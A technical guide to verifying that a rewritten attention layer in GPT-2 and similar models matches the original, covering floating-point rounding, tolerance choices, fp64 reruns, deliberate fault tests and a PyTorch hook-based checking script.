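Each problem on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the accuracy figures are coarse. This may be why fp16 scores worse than bf16 for one model. Comparing the generated texts shows the effect of precision more clearly. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the first model in the table gave diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in bf16 and still to 2.2% in fp32.

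Yuan and colleagues show one such point of divergence. In one run, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "know" has 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The first pair corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two logits, the distance between neighboring bf16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits lie in that range, rounding one to the next number is enough to create or remove the gap.

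Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia GPU (A100, L40S and H100) using three models and four benchmarks. At every position they recorded the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, and how much it shifted from one GPU type to another. A margin of 1 nat makes the top token $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the second. Typical margins were 4 to 19 nats, but about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie. The median shift was 0.063 nats in bf16 and between 0.00002 and 0.00004 nats with fp32 arithmetic.

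For small shifts, the share of positions with a margin below the shift is roughly proportional to the shift, with a factor between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. Half of these positions flip, because the shift has to go in the right direction. With a factor of 0.1, a shift of 0.063 nats flips 0.3% of tokens, so a 500-token answer has about an 80% chance of changing somewhere. A shift of 0.00002 nats lowers that chance to about 0.05%. Cooper and colleagues made a more careful version of this estimate, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. Because the relation is proportional, ten times less noise means ten times fewer flips, and only identical bits eliminate them.

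A single changed token usually changes the text that follows. Gond and colleagues processed 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. Most then differed again almost immediately, because each new token depends on all earlier ones.

### Bit-identical inference and its cost

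Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast is one of several attempts to remove these differences. It stores weights in bf16 but converts them to fp32 for each matrix product, which makes flips rare without fixing the order of addition. With LayerCast, none of the seven shapes in Cooper and colleagues' test matrices gave the same bits on all three GPU types. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88 to 99% of the outputs differed, by at most 0.000005 of the output's scale.

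ReproFuse splits and adds each sum in a fixed order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. Instead of tensor cores, it uses fused multiply-adds, whose rounding the IEEE floating-point standard specifies exactly. For each of the seven shapes tested, the three GPUs then gave identical bits.

With the standard bf16 setup, complete answers differed between at least two GPU types on 31 to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, they differed on at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, they differed on a single problem in one of twelve combinations. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention kernel in the first layer, which ReproFuse does not replace. The kernel's output on the H100 differed from its output on the other two GPU types by about $6\times10^{-8}$, and the difference grew through the later layers until it decided an almost exact tie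 between two tokens, the only flip in 381,426 tokens.

LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, does not change the fast kernels. It generates tokens normally, then recomputes a fixed number of them at a time in batches of constant shape. If the two results disagree, it goes back to the last matching token. Only requests that need repeatable text incur this extra computation.

| Approach | What it keeps identical | Reported cost |
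|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | Nothing for certain, but flips become rare | fp32 arithmetic; 34% less memory than full fp32 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Bits for any batch size on the same hardware | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 in Thinking Machines' test; 24 to 36% lower throughput in Gond and colleagues' main tests |
| LLM-42 | Text of the requests that ask for it | At most 11% of tokens recomputed when every request asks for it |
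| ReproFuse | Bits of all linear layers across three GPU types | No tensor cores; 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

Estimates of how much batch-invariant kernels reduce speed vary a good deal. Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 20% for matrix products alone, while Gond and colleagues measured 63% for one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B. In a third test, adding one request that required repeatable text to ten ordinary ones cut the whole server's speed by 56%, because all eleven had to use the slower kernels. With LLM-42, the loss in the same situation was about 2%.

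These systems fix the order of operations within one formula. The factored form is a different formula, so none of them makes a rewritten layer match the original bit for bit. They can still help with a check by making the small differences the same on every run.

### Compare logits on fixed text

Comparing generated text is a poor way to check a rewrite, because it can pass an incorrect rewrite or fail a correct one. A correct rewrite can fail because a harmless rounding difference may change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that changes all the text after it.

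An incorrect rewrite can pass a check that compares only output tokens. Suppose a mistake shifts the margin between the top two logits by 0.01 nats, hundreds of times the shift that Cooper and colleagues found with fp32 arithmetic. By the estimate above, this flips about one token in 2,000, so a 50-token answer stays the same about 39 times out of 40.

The better test is to give both versions the same fixed tokens and compare the logits at every position, or the log-probabilities if the rewrite centers the unembedding. A 33-token sentence then yields about 1.66 million numbers from GPT-2 small instead of 33 top-token choices. The comparison also shows the size of each difference, even when it is too small to change the top token. Cooper and colleagues likewise measure shifts only up to the first token on which two runs disagree, because the models' inputs differ after that point.

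Comparing two runs requires identical token IDs, because the same typed prompt can produce different ones. Llama 3.2's chat template, which wraps a user's message before the model reads it, inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' runs extended past midnight, the changed date alone made the GPUs appear to disagree on up to 37.6% of the problems.

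## Telling rounding from a mistake: reference, error measure and tolerance

Comparing a rewritten layer with the original requires a reference, an error measure that condenses many small differences into one or two numbers, and a tolerance for those numbers.

### The usual test

Most numerical libraries compare an output $a$ with a reference $b$ entry by entry. They accept the output if every entry satisfies

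$$|a-b| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\,|b|.$$

The relative part, $\text{rtol}\,|b|$, allows larger errors for larger numbers, because rounding errors grow with the size of the number. The absolute part, atol, matters near zero, where the relative part almost vanishes.

Swapping $a$ and $b$ can change whether the check passes, because only $b$ appears on the right side of the inequality. With atol = 0 and rtol = 0.1, an output of 100 passes against a reference of 111, since the difference of 11 is below the limit of 11.1, but an output of 111 fails against a reference of 100, where the limit is 10. The order rarely matters at the small tolerances used in an attention check, but a faulty $b$ that is far too large also raises the allowed error. $b$ should therefore be the original layer's result.

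PyTorch's function `torch.testing.assert_close` chooses its default tolerances by number format. If the two inputs have different formats, it uses the larger tolerances.

| Format | Default rtol | The same in units of $u$ | Default atol |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | $10^{-7}$ | 900 million | $10^{-7}$ |
| fp32 | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 22 | $10^{-5}$ |
| fp16 | $10^{-3}$ | 2 | $10^{-5}$ |
| bf16 | $1.6\times10^{-2}$ | 4 | $10^{-5}$ |

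According to the blogger drisspg (2025), these defaults allow only for rounding error. In the 16-bit formats they allow only a few roundings, so a correct attention output can fail. In fp64 they are extremely loose. A second function, `torch.allclose`, defaults to rtol = $10^{-5}$ and atol = $10^{-8}$ for every format. These tolerances are far too strict for bf16, where a single rounding can change a number by 0.39%.

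Infinite values need separate treatment. Many programs set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, and subtracting minus infinity from itself gives NaN ("not a number"). Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a check that raises an error when the largest difference is *greater* than the tolerance will miss it, while one that passes when the difference is *at most* the tolerance will reject it. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that speed up programs, requires NaNs and infinities to appear at the same positions in both outputs.

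### How one tolerance can be too loose and another too strict

Suppose the true entries of a head's output are all about 0.005 in size. With atol = 0.01, a program that returns only zeros passes, because each entry is off by 0.005. A program that gets every sign wrong is off by 0.01 and passes too.

Setting atol to zero causes the opposite problem. In fp32, $(1000 + 0.0001) - 1000$ gives 0.000122, because fp32 numbers near 1000 are 0.000061 apart. The same sum in another order, $(1000 - 1000) + 0.0001$, gives 0.0001. Both computations are correct, but their results differ by 22%, so a purely relative test with rtol = $1.3\times10^{-6}$ fails. Attention scores near zero often come from large products that cancel in this way.

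Setting atol in proportion to the size of the reference avoids the first problem. With entries of about 0.005, an atol of 0.1% of the largest entry is 0.000005, so the all-zero output fails with an error 1,000 times the tolerance.

### Largest difference, relative norm error and divergence

The simplest summary of many differences is the largest one, $\max|a-b|$. Another is the relative norm error,

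$$\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert_2}{\lVert b\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The two respond to different mistakes. The table gives approximate values for a layer output of 33 tokens, or 25,344 entries, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| What differs | Largest difference | Relative norm error |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry rounded to bf16 | 0.01 | 0.15% |
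| One entry off by 1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Every entry 1% too large | 0.04 | 1% |
| One token's vector replaced by zeros | 3 | 17% |
| Everything replaced by zeros | 4 | 100% |

A single wrong entry is easier to detect with the largest difference than with the norm, which it barely changes. GPT-2 small produces 1.66 million logits for a 33-token sentence, and one logit off by the typical size of a logit would contribute only 0.08% to the relative error measured by the norm, less than rounding to bf16 does. The norm is better for detecting a small error that affects all entries, and it gives an all-zero output an error of 100% at any scale.

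Budanaz and colleagues use both kinds of test. For bf16 they set atol = 0.01 and rtol = 0.03, so the entry-by-entry test alone would accept the all-zero output from the example above. Their second test requires the relative norm error to be at most rtol. The all-zero output fails this test because its relative norm error is 100%, above the 3% limit.

For the logits at the end of a model, one can also compare the predicted probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original's probabilities $p_i$ and the rewrite's probabilities $q_i$ is

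$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change it, so it works even when the rewrite centers the unembedding. For small logit errors $\delta_i$, it is approximately half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta).$$

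If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and one logit is off by 0.02, the divergence is 0.00005. An error ten times smaller gives a divergence a hundred times smaller, so a tiny divergence can come from a much larger logit error. Errors on improbable tokens barely affect the divergence. A logit that is off by 3, on a token with probability $10^{-8}$, adds only about $1.6\times10^{-7}$.

Divergence is therefore a good measure of whether a difference matters for the model's predictions, but it is a poor test of whether two programs compute the same function because it is less sensitive than the largest difference in logits or log-probabilities. When the expected divergence is very small, calculating it requires fp64, since fp32 errors in the log-probabilities can be larger than the divergence.

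### Setting the tolerance from the length of the sum

Longer sums accumulate more rounding error, so a tolerance that suits short sums may reject correct long ones. Neale and Brown (2026), in *Investigating ET-SoC-1 Vector and Parallel Performance with sGEMM*, dealt with this when they tested fp32 matrix products on a chip with over a thousand small processor cores. They compared each result with that of OpenBLAS, a standard library for CPUs, using rtol = $10^{-3}$ and

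$$\text{atol} = 10^{-4} + 2\times10^{-7}K,$$

where $K$ is the number of products in each sum. At $K = 4{,}096$ this gives 0.00092. A fixed atol of $10^{-4}$ would lie below the noise floor there: Neale and Brown report that even OpenBLAS and cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library, disagree on one element. For results in TF32 or fp16 they use much looser values, atol = 0.1 and rtol = 0.02.

For the 768-term sums in GPT-2 small, the fp32 formula gives an atol of 0.00025. But the formula's constants suit the size of the numbers in Neale and Brown's matrices. For a head whose outputs are about 0.005, that tolerance is 5% of a typical entry.

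Budanaz and colleagues include the scale in the formula. They raise atol to at least

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\ell}\;\lVert b\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of terms, $\lVert b\rVert_\infty$ is the largest entry of the reference, and $\varepsilon = 2u$ for the format in which the program adds. The square root reflects the typical growth of rounding error, whereas Neale and Brown's formula follows the worst case. With 768 terms in fp32, the result is 0.00033% of the largest entry. If $\varepsilon\sqrt\ell$ reaches rtol in fp32 or fp64, the benchmark declares the case ungradeable instead of marking the answer wrong. For sums in 16-bit formats it replaces $\varepsilon\sqrt\ell$ with $\tfrac12\varepsilon(\lceil\log_2\ell\rceil+1)$, the bound for a balanced tree.

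Even this formula can be too strict when large terms cancel. For the batch-size example from Thinking Machines, with 4,096-term sums and outputs of up to 1.7 million, the formula gives an atol of 13, but the harmless difference was 1,669. The relative part of the test doesn't help for outputs near zero.

The rounding error depends on the size of the terms being summed, but the formula uses the size of the result. This can be fixed with one extra matrix product, $|X|\,|W|$, where every entry of $X$ and $W$ is replaced by its absolute value. Each entry of the product is the sum of the magnitudes of the terms in the corresponding output entry. In the example these sums are about 2 billion, so multiplying them by $u\sqrt K$ gives a tolerance of about 7,600, which accepts the difference of 1,669.

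Another remedy is to change the test inputs. Budanaz and colleagues repaired the inputs of 201 programs from older benchmarks. On some of the original inputs, cancellation had made it impossible to accept a harmless reordering and still reject wrong outputs.

### Setting it from measured noise

Measuring rounding noise is often easier than predicting it. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people adding new models to the library, gives typical values for the largest difference between the TransformerLens and Hugging Face versions of the same model after one forward pass.

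| Format | Attention code | Typical largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | Ordinary ("eager") | Below $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| fp32 | PyTorch's fused function ("sdpa") | Below $5\times10^{-4}$ |
| bf16 | Ordinary | Below $10^{-2}$ |

The guide treats a difference of $10^{-4}$ or more as suspicious in fp32 with ordinary attention code. Fused code can exceed this without any mistake, so TransformerLens recommends the ordinary code for equality checks. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* reports that FlashAttention in bf16 deviated roughly ten times as much as ordinary attention in an isolated forward pass.

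These tolerances come from one codebase and are absolute, so a test that applies the bf16 tolerance of $10^{-2}$ to a single head with outputs near 0.005 will accept an output of all zeros. The two versions in TransformerLens' comparison also use the same attention formula. The factored form rounds different intermediate values, so its rounding error may be larger.

It is safer to measure the rounding noise on the same inputs, text length and hardware as the actual check. Comparing two correct programs that add in different orders gives a useful estimate, as does comparing the same program in two number formats. Running one program twice in the same format doesn't reveal the noise, because on most hardware the two outputs are identical.

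The tolerance also needs a margin above the measured noise. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, use a factor of 3. They test matrix products on GPUs with a version of Freivalds' check: for a claimed product $C = AB$ and a few random vectors as the columns of $X$, they compute the residual

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert A(BX) - CX\rVert_\infty}{\lVert CX\rVert_\infty + \epsilon},$$

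with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The tolerance is three times the largest residual that they observed in correct runs.

| Product | Residual | Verdict at a tolerance of $6.06\times10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| fp16, correct | $3.06\times10^{-4}$ | Accepted |
| The same with one bit flipped | $2.01\times10^{-3}$ | Rejected |
| Computed in an 8-bit format | $1.58\times10^{-3}$ | Rejected |
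| Recomputed with fp32 sums | $2.74\times10^{-4}$ | Accepted |

The tolerance implies that the largest residual during calibration was $2.02\times10^{-4}$. Both correct products in the table have larger residuals, so without the margin the check would have wrongly rejected them.

### Setting it from the baseline's own error

In *Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a question on PyTorch's discussion forum, a user compares the outputs of two attention functions. The outputs differ by about 0.001 in the first layer and by 0.3 to 0.5 by layer 12, and the user asks whether this is rounding or a bug. These differences alone aren't enough to tell, because either function or both could be inaccurate.

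A third computation in higher precision measures each function's error separately. The tests that come with FlashAttention work this way. They compute a reference $r$ in fp32, then run ordinary PyTorch attention and FlashAttention in the 16-bit format under test. With $b$ for the ordinary result and $a$ for FlashAttention's, the core of the rule is

$$\max|a-r| \le 2\,\max|b-r|.$$

The new code's largest error may be at most twice the ordinary code's. For a check of the factored form, $r$ can be the original layer in fp64, $b$ the original layer in fp32 and $a$ the factored form in fp32.

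In the hand-worked head, the more exact value of token 2's first output coordinate is 2.3649. On the three-digit machine, the standard form gives 2.36, an error of 0.0049, so the limit is twice that, 0.0098. The factored form gives 2.37, an error of 0.0051, and passes. The transposed $W_{QK}$ gives 3, an error of 0.635, and fails because its error is about 65 times the limit.

This rule requires no estimate of the scale, the sum length or the effect of cancellation, because all of these affect the baseline too. It needs a small constant added to the right-hand side, because a baseline can be exact, for instance on a one-token text where the attention weight is 1, and the limit would then be zero.

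The factor of 2 is a convention. The last step in computing an attention score in GPT-2 small sums 64 products in the standard form and 768 in the factored form, so a correct rewrite could have more than twice the baseline's error. If it does, the next test shows whether the excess is rounding.

### Repeating the check in fp64

The unit roundoff of fp64 is about 540 million times smaller than that of fp32, so running both versions in fp64 shrinks rounding differences by roughly that factor. A difference caused by a mistake in the formula stays the same size. TransformerLens gives this as a low-effort test for suspected noise, in which a drop of about eight orders of magnitude means rounding and an unchanged difference means a bug.

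The fp64 rerun can reveal mistakes that are smaller than fp32 noise. Suppose a rewrite sets the small constant in RMSNorm to $10^{-5}$ where the model uses $10^{-6}$. For a vector with mean square 1, the relative change in the output is about $4.5\times10^{-6}$. For entries around 1, this is about a tenth of the $5\times10^{-5}$ that counts as normal fp32 noise in TransformerLens. In fp64, that noise shrinks to about $10^{-13}$, but the error from the wrong constant stays at $4.5\times10^{-6}$.

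The tester has to set the tolerance by hand here, because the fp64 default of `assert_close`, $10^{-7}$, would accept errors a million times larger than that noise.

Three things can mislead someone who relies on the rerun. The first is weights that a program merged or folded in fp32 before converting them to fp64. The conversion is exact, but it doesn't restore digits already lost. In the one-token head that kept three digits, the machine stored the merged weight 7.437 as 7.44. Even if all later arithmetic is exact, the factored form gives 8.2584 and the standard form 8.2551. This difference of 0.0033 looks like a mistake, and extra precision after the merge can't remove it. Converting the original weights to fp64 before merging them avoids the problem.

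Operations with a fixed format have a similar effect. Some model code converts numbers to fp32 for the softmax or RMSNorm, regardless of the model's format. This improves precision in a bf16 model but reduces it in an fp64 one. If only one version contains the conversion, the two disagree by around $10^{-7}$ relative to the size of the numbers. If both contain it, nearly equal inputs usually round to the same fp32 number but occasionally to adjacent ones. If the difference falls by two or three orders of magnitude and then stops falling, that is a reason to search the code for conversions to fp32.

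Finally, a rewrite that passes the fp64 rerun may still be too inaccurate in the format where it will run. LayerNorm needs the variance of a vector's coordinates, and one correct formula for this is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For the coordinates 1000.01 and 999.99, the variance is 0.0001, and the formula subtracts 1,000,000 from 1,000,000.0001. Near a million, fp64 numbers are about $10^{-10}$ apart, so the result is accurate to several digits. But fp32 numbers there are 0.0625 apart, so the result is 0 at best. A rewrite using this formula would agree with the original when both run in fp64, but comparing the fp32 rewrite with the fp64 original would expose the problem.

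Higher precision is also less reliable for rewrites that decompose matrices. According to PyTorch's documentation, fp64 often helps with numerical problems in linear algebra but doesn't solve them in all cases. The documentation suggests inspecting the matrix's singular values or its condition number, which measures how strongly the matrix can amplify small errors.

### A case where noise and real failures had the same size

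Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, had to separate exact zeros from small positive numbers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers to estimate how influence spreads between tokens. To allow for the residual stream, it replaces each pattern $A$ with $\tfrac12(I + A)$. The Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa(A)$ measures how far apart the two most dissimilar rows of a pattern are, from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no overlap. A known bound says that

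$$\kappa\big(\tfrac12(I+A)\big) \le \tfrac12\big(1+\kappa(A)\big),$$

and Rola asks how often the two sides are equal in trained models. A program answers this by subtracting the left side from the right and checking whether the gap is zero.

In fp32, the computed gap reached $1.2\times10^{-7}$ on random matrices for which equality holds. This is about as large as the smallest genuine failures in the trained models, so no threshold could separate rounding error from genuine failures. In fp64, the gap on the same kind of matrices stayed below $3\times10^{-16}$.

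The models computed their attention patterns in fp32 as usual, and Rola converted each finished pattern to fp64 before calculating the gap. This was enough because Rola was studying the pattern that the model actually produced. Checking a rewritten layer means testing whether two programs produce the same pattern, so the check needs fp64 from the first step.

Rola then counted a gap below $10^{-10}$ as zero. Of the 562,752 gaps computed from the pretrained models' head-averaged patterns, all but one were either below $10^{-14}$ or at least $10^{-7}$. The exception was $6\times10^{-8}$, so any threshold between $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-7}$ gives the same counts to within one. A different test, which looks for the pair of tokens that determines the coefficient, gave the same result in all 6,144 cases for each of two models.

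The separation was less clean for individual heads. Moving the threshold within the range changed the share of exact cases by up to 0.25 percentage points on ordinary tokens, and by up to 1.6 points when Rola included the special tokens of the image model DINOv2. Plotting the differences on a logarithmic scale before choosing a tolerance shows how clean the separation is.

### Testing the check with deliberate faults

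A check can pass because the rewrite is correct or because the tolerance is too loose. To test the tolerance, one can break the rewrite on purpose and see whether the check fails.

In the hand-worked head, the two correct forms differ by 0.01 on the three-digit machine. With Alpay and Başaran's factor of 3, the tolerance is 0.03. The table shows the effect of four faults on the head's output, calculated without rounding.

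| Fault | Largest change in the output | Detected at 0.03? |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{QK}$ transposed | 0.635 | Yes |
| Mask missing, so token 1 also attends to token 2 | 0.365 | Yes |
| Scores 22% too large | 0.09 | Yes |
| One entry of $W_V$ 1% too large | 0.007 | No |

On this machine, no tolerance can both accept the correct rewrite and reliably detect the last fault, because the fault's effect is smaller than the rounding error. Higher precision or a direct comparison of the merged matrices would reveal it. A useful set of test faults includes some this small, because larger ones, such as a transposed matrix, fail almost any reasonable check.

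Alpay and Başaran used deliberate faults to test a different safeguard, which is to repeat a computation and compare the results. They altered an attention computation and, separately, a scatter operation, which adds numbers into selected positions of an array. Each fault was identical on every run, so the difference between runs was exactly zero.

| Operation | Residual when correct | Residual with the fault | Difference between runs |
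|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $2.00\times10^{-3}$ | $2.22\times10^{-1}$ | 0 |
| Scatter | $1.03\times10^{-7}$ | $7.95\times10^{-4}$ | 0 |

The check that caught the attention fault recomputes the scores and the softmax in fp32 and compares the result with the claimed output. The fault raised the residual by a factor of 111. The check also confirms that each row of attention weights sums to 1, which held to within $2.4\times10^{-7}$. That condition is weak by itself because a transposed $W_{QK}$ produces wrong weights whose rows still sum to 1.

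Budanaz and colleagues tested their tolerances more broadly. They took the fp64 output of every program in two parts of their benchmark, corrupted it in 17 ways, and counted how often the entry-by-entry test accepted the result. The acceptance rate was at most 2.1% for short loop programs and at most 7.0% for scientific programs. Adding the limit on the relative norm error reduced the rate for scientific programs to at most 3.2%.

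They also measured how close correct programs come to the error limits. Compiler-optimized versions reached at most 0.038 of the norm limit, so a limit 26 times smaller would still have accepted them all. This suggests that many tolerances could be far tighter, though the result covers fp64 outputs of loop and scientific programs, not attention layers in 16-bit formats. The corruptions also act on finished outputs, whereas a fault inside an attention layer passes through the softmax first, which can shrink it. It is therefore better to test an attention check by putting faults into the weights and the code.

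An accidental fault gave similar evidence for the chip design by Shashank. Its tests compare fp32 results with an fp64 reference, using a relative tolerance of

$$2^{-20}\Big(1+\tfrac{\log_2 K}{8}\Big)$$

for sums of $K$ terms, plus an absolute part of $10^{-6}$. One test program fed a result that the chip had already rounded to bf16 into another matrix product, which the tolerance did not allow for. The error was 5,340 times the limit. The unit roundoff of bf16 is $2^{-8}$, or 4,096 times $2^{-20}$, so a tight fp32 tolerance makes a single unplanned rounding to bf16 obvious. In the compliant training tests, all 78,292 entries that the test compared with a tolerance passed.

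### Why the reference has to be independent

Suppose the correct output is $f(X)$, and both the rewrite and its reference contain the same mistake $e(X)$. The check then computes

$$\big(f(X)+e(X)\big)-\big(f(X)+e(X)\big) = 0$$

for every input and at every tolerance. The fp64 rerun removes the remaining rounding differences and makes the agreement look even better.

In attention checks, this happens most often because the two versions share code. If both load their weights through a function that transposes $W_O$ wrongly, they produce the same wrong output. A shared rotary embedding function that rotates coordinates in the wrong direction has the same effect, as does a shared mask that is off by one token. It also happens without shared code when one person misreads a formula and writes both versions from it.

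More copies of the same check don't help either. Alpay and Başaran show that when the random vector $X$ in their own method is fixed and public, someone who knows it can alter a matrix product by 50% of its norm without changing the residual. A coordinated version of the attack went undetected across four devices that returned identical bits. Deriving the vector from the claimed output prevents this, because nobody can then know the vector in advance. An honest tester faces no attacker but needs fresh inputs for a similar reason.

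The natural reference is the output of the original model, run with its own code and weights. A high-precision reference should be that same code run in fp64, including any steps normally fixed to fp32. If the rewrite reuses some of the original's functions, such as the normalization, the check can't detect errors in those functions, so they need their own test. A fault deliberately added to a shared function changes both outputs equally, so the check still passes, which shows the tester that it doesn't cover that function.

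## Running the check and locating a mismatch

When checking the factored form, the two versions should differ only in the formula. If their inputs or settings also differ, the result reflects those differences as well as the rewrite.

### Conditions to fix first

- Load both versions from the same weight file.
- Pass token IDs, not text. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the library by default puts a beginning-of-text token in front of any string, even for models that never saw one in training. One version would then read 34 tokens and the other 33.
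- Switch off dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code applies it to the attention pattern and again to the layer's output. If two runs of the original on the same input differ noticeably, dropout is probably still on.
- Use fp32 throughout, and switch off TF32 on a GPU.
- Select the ordinary ("eager") attention code on both sides.
- If a batch contains padding, compare only the real tokens.

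Eager code returns the attention pattern and avoids some bugs in fused code. For example, GPT-2's configuration has an option that divides the scores by the layer's number as well as by 8. Hugging Face's fused attention code silently ignored this option until a code change from early 2026, *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention*, repaired it. Before the fix, with the option on, eager code divided the sixth layer's scores by 48 and fused code divided them by 8, so a correct rewrite would have failed a check against the fused version.

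Padding can make equivalent layers appear mismatched. A Hugging Face forum user found that two versions of the Transformers library gave different GPT-2 outputs, but only at masked positions. John6666 (2025), in *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, suggested that this happened because the newer version switched to fused attention by default. Real tokens never attend to those positions, so the difference is harmless, but it would determine the result of a test that takes the largest difference over all positions.

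The strict settings are slow on larger models. *Numerical Stability*, a page from Bergson, a library that computes gradients for individual training examples, reports that a job with OLMo-2-1B took 141 seconds with full fp32 and unfused attention, compared with 46 seconds with bf16. For the smaller Pythia-160M, the times were 41 and 31 seconds. An equality check needs only a few runs, so the extra time is usually acceptable.

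### One head of GPT-2 small

Hugging Face's code keeps the query, key and value weights of all 12 heads in one matrix, `c_attn`, with 768 rows and 2,304 columns. The first 768 columns produce the queries, the next 768 the keys and the last 768 the values. Within each group, head $h$ (counting from 0) has columns $64h$ to $64h+63$. In the output matrix, `c_proj`, the head has rows $64h$ to $64h+63$.

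The program below saves the inputs and outputs of `c_attn` and `c_proj` using hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. Each iteration of the loop checks one head.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32 = False   # matters only on a GPU
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "openai-community/gpt2", torch_dtype=torch.float32,
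    attn_implementation="eager").eval()         # eval() turns dropout off

layer, n, d = 5, 33, 64
attn, saved = model.transformer.h[layer].attn, {}
attn.c_attn.register_forward_hook(
    lambda m, inp, out: saved.update(X=inp[0][0], QKV=out[0]))
attn.c_proj.register_forward_hook(
    lambda m, inp, out: saved.update(Z=inp[0][0], O=out[0]))

def compare(name, a, b):   # largest difference, relative norm error
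    print(name, (a - b).abs().max().item(),
          ((a - b).norm() / b.norm()).item())

with torch.no_grad():
    ids = torch.randint(0, 50257, (1, n))
    pattern = model(ids, output_attentions=True).attentions[layer][0]

    # the constant 1 carries the biases
    X1 = torch.cat([saved["X"], torch.ones_like(saved["X"][:, :1])], dim=1)
    W = torch.cat([attn.c_attn.weight, attn.c_attn.bias[None]])
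    W_Q, W_K, W_V = W.split(768, dim=1)
    q, k, _ = saved["QKV"].split(768, dim=1)
    allowed = torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool).tril()
    total = attn.c_proj.bias

    for h in range(12):
        s = slice(h * d, (h + 1) * d)
        W_O = attn.c_proj.weight[s]
        W_QK, W_OV = W_Q[:, s] @ W_K[:, s].T, W_V[:, s] @ W_O

        S = X1 @ W_QK @ X1.T / d**0.5
        A = S.masked_fill(~allowed, float("-inf")).softmax(-1)
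        O = A @ (X1 @ W_OV)
        total = total + O

        S_ref = q[:, s] @ k[:, s].T / d**0.5
        compare(f"head {h} scores", S[allowed], S_ref[allowed])
        compare(f"head {h} pattern", A, pattern[h])
        compare(f"head {h} output", O, saved["Z"][:, s] @ W_O)
    compare("whole layer", total, saved["O"])
```

The score comparison skips later tokens, because the program gives them a score of minus infinity while Hugging Face's code uses the most negative number the format can hold. For the fp64 rerun, adding `.double()` after `.eval()` converts the weights before the program merges them.

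GPT-2's code never returns the raw scores or the output of a single head, so the program must compute part of these references itself. A wrong scale in both `S` and `S_ref` would therefore pass the score comparison but fail the pattern comparison, because the reference pattern comes directly from the model. Similarly, if `W_O` held the wrong rows, the head's output would still match its reference, but the sum over all heads would not match the layer's output.

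The comparisons follow the order of the computation. A mistake affects every result after it, so the tester should stop at the first disagreement and look for the cause there. The last two rows of the table below extend the check beyond the program.

| Quantity | Likely causes if the first disagreement is here |
|---|---|
| Scores before the softmax | $W_{QK}$, query or key bias, scale, rotation |
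| Attention pattern | Mask, score cap, attention sink |
| Head output | $W_{OV}$, value bias |
| Sum over heads plus output bias | Missing or repeated head, wrong rows of $W_O$, output bias |
| Residual stream after the layer | Output added to the normalized copy $X$ instead of the residual stream |
| Log-probabilities | Later layers, final normalization, unembedding |

A dropped key bias is the exception in GPT-2, where the scores disagree but everything from the pattern onwards is correct.

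Replacing `W_QK` with `W_QK.T` in the line for `S` is a quick way to confirm that the program can fail.

### A whole model

A complete model has many more intermediate results to compare. TransformerLens' `run_with_cache(ids)` returns the logits and the intermediate results its hooks saved. TransformerLens recommends comparing these with Hugging Face's outputs stage by stage. Hugging Face's model returns the residual stream before each block with `output_hidden_states=True` and the attention patterns with `output_attentions=True`. A block is an attention layer followed by an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Block numbers start at 0 here.

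| Stage | TransformerLens hook | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering block $i$ | `blocks.{i}.hook_in` | `hidden_states[i]` |
| Normalized copy $X$ | `blocks.{i}.ln1.hook_out` | Own hook, or recompute from `hidden_states[i]` |
| Queries, keys, values | `blocks.{i}.attn.q.hook_out`, and likewise `k`, `v` | Own hook on the attention module |
| Attention pattern | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_pattern` | `attentions[i]` |
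| Attention output | `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` | Own hook on the attention module |
| Residual stream leaving block $i$ | `blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post` | `hidden_states[i+1]` |
| Logits | `unembed.hook_out` | `logits` |

Two GPT-2 entries in this table can cause mismatches that look like bugs at the beginning or end of a correct model. `hidden_states[0]` already contains the position vectors, so it doesn't match TransformerLens' `embed.hook_out`, which holds only the token vectors. `hidden_states[12]` has already passed through the final LayerNorm, so it doesn't match the residual stream leaving block 11.

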